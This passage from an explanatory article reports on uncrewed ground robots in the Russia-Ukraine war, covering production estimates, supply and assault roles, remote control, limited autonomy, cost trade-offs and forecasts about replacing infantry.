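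The number of ground robots is uncertain on both sides. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said in April 2025 that the troops had received several hundred in 2024 and would receive ten times as many in 2025. That would mean thousands, but in April 2026 StateWatch still put Russian output at hundreds a year. Either the plan fell short or much of the production was not counted, which is possible because Belousov also said that each group of forces was building its own robots. For Ukraine, The Telegraph's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026) gives a far larger figure in its headline, but that is not necessarily how many are working at the front on a given day.

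The typical machine is a low tracked platform that soldiers can fit with a cargo bed, a stretcher or a machine gun. Russia's most common model, the Courier, carries up to 200 kilograms, and its chassis costs about a million roubles, or 11,000 dollars. Nearly half of the models in StateWatch's table are meant at least partly for supply. Others lay or clear mines, carry explosives into dugouts and explode there, or bring small drones closer to their targets. StateWatch says that Russian units have mainly used the robots for strikes, reconnaissance and escorting assault groups, but it considers supply the most promising use. The state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* gave supply more weight, reporting in October 2026 that robots were doing up to 90 per cent of supply tasks in some sectors.

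StateWatch cites a similar figure, about 90 per cent, for the share of deliveries to Ukrainian troops on the Pokrovsk front that are uncrewed, but also an estimate that ground robots account for only 0.2 per cent or so of all logistics. Both can be true because trains and lorries carry nearly all supplies most of the way, and robots take over for the last few kilometres, where a driver is most likely to die. Robots may therefore save many lives even though they carry a tiny share of the tonnage.

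Operators steer nearly all of these robots by radio, fibre-optic cable or satellite link. Their autonomy is largely in driving. Some Russian models can return to base when they lose the signal, and *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* says current machines can also continue along a preset route. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes the autonomous functions to date as specific aids, such as highlighting identified enemy positions for the operator.

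Money is part of the reason, because autonomy needs more cameras, better chips and more power, and a robot at the front may survive only a few trips. An army that expects to lose a robot within a week will usually prefer three simple ones to one advanced one. This also helps explain what happened to Marker, which was built to explore abilities that are too expensive for robots likely to be destroyed in the war. Jamming is a reason to want autonomy, but a fibre-optic cable is for now a cheaper solution, even though shrapnel can cut it.

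Robots now fight more often than they did. After Ukrainian robots captured a Russian position, RAND's commentary called the capture a milestone that "shouldn’t be over-interpreted". In July 2026 the Russian broadcaster BFM reported that Russian forces had repelled an attack by two tracked Ukrainian robots with machine guns in the Zaporizhzhia region. Machines can take a position more easily than they can hold it. In CNN's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, compared ground robots on captured ground to tanks without infantry support.

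So far, robots have mostly taken over dangerous journeys and some assaults, while infantry still hold the front line. According to RAND, remote-controlled robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. This is closer to the change Grigoriev described, in which soldiers "gradually" become operators, than to the faster and more selective replacement Davydov described.

Ukrainians disagree about how much further this will go. In June 2026 the member of parliament Ruslan Gorbenko said in Komersant Ukrainian's *Half of the infantry could be replaced by robots* that ground robots could perform about 30 per cent of infantry tasks by the end of the year and half in 2027. This was a goal, and robots that performed half the tasks would not necessarily replace half the soldiers, since the same infantryman may both carry ammunition and hold a trench. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands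 a company that uses such machines, expected them to help with supply and evacuation but not to replace people soon. He explained in Online.UA's *Robots won't replace people completely in Russia's war against Ukraine* that the front still needs hands.
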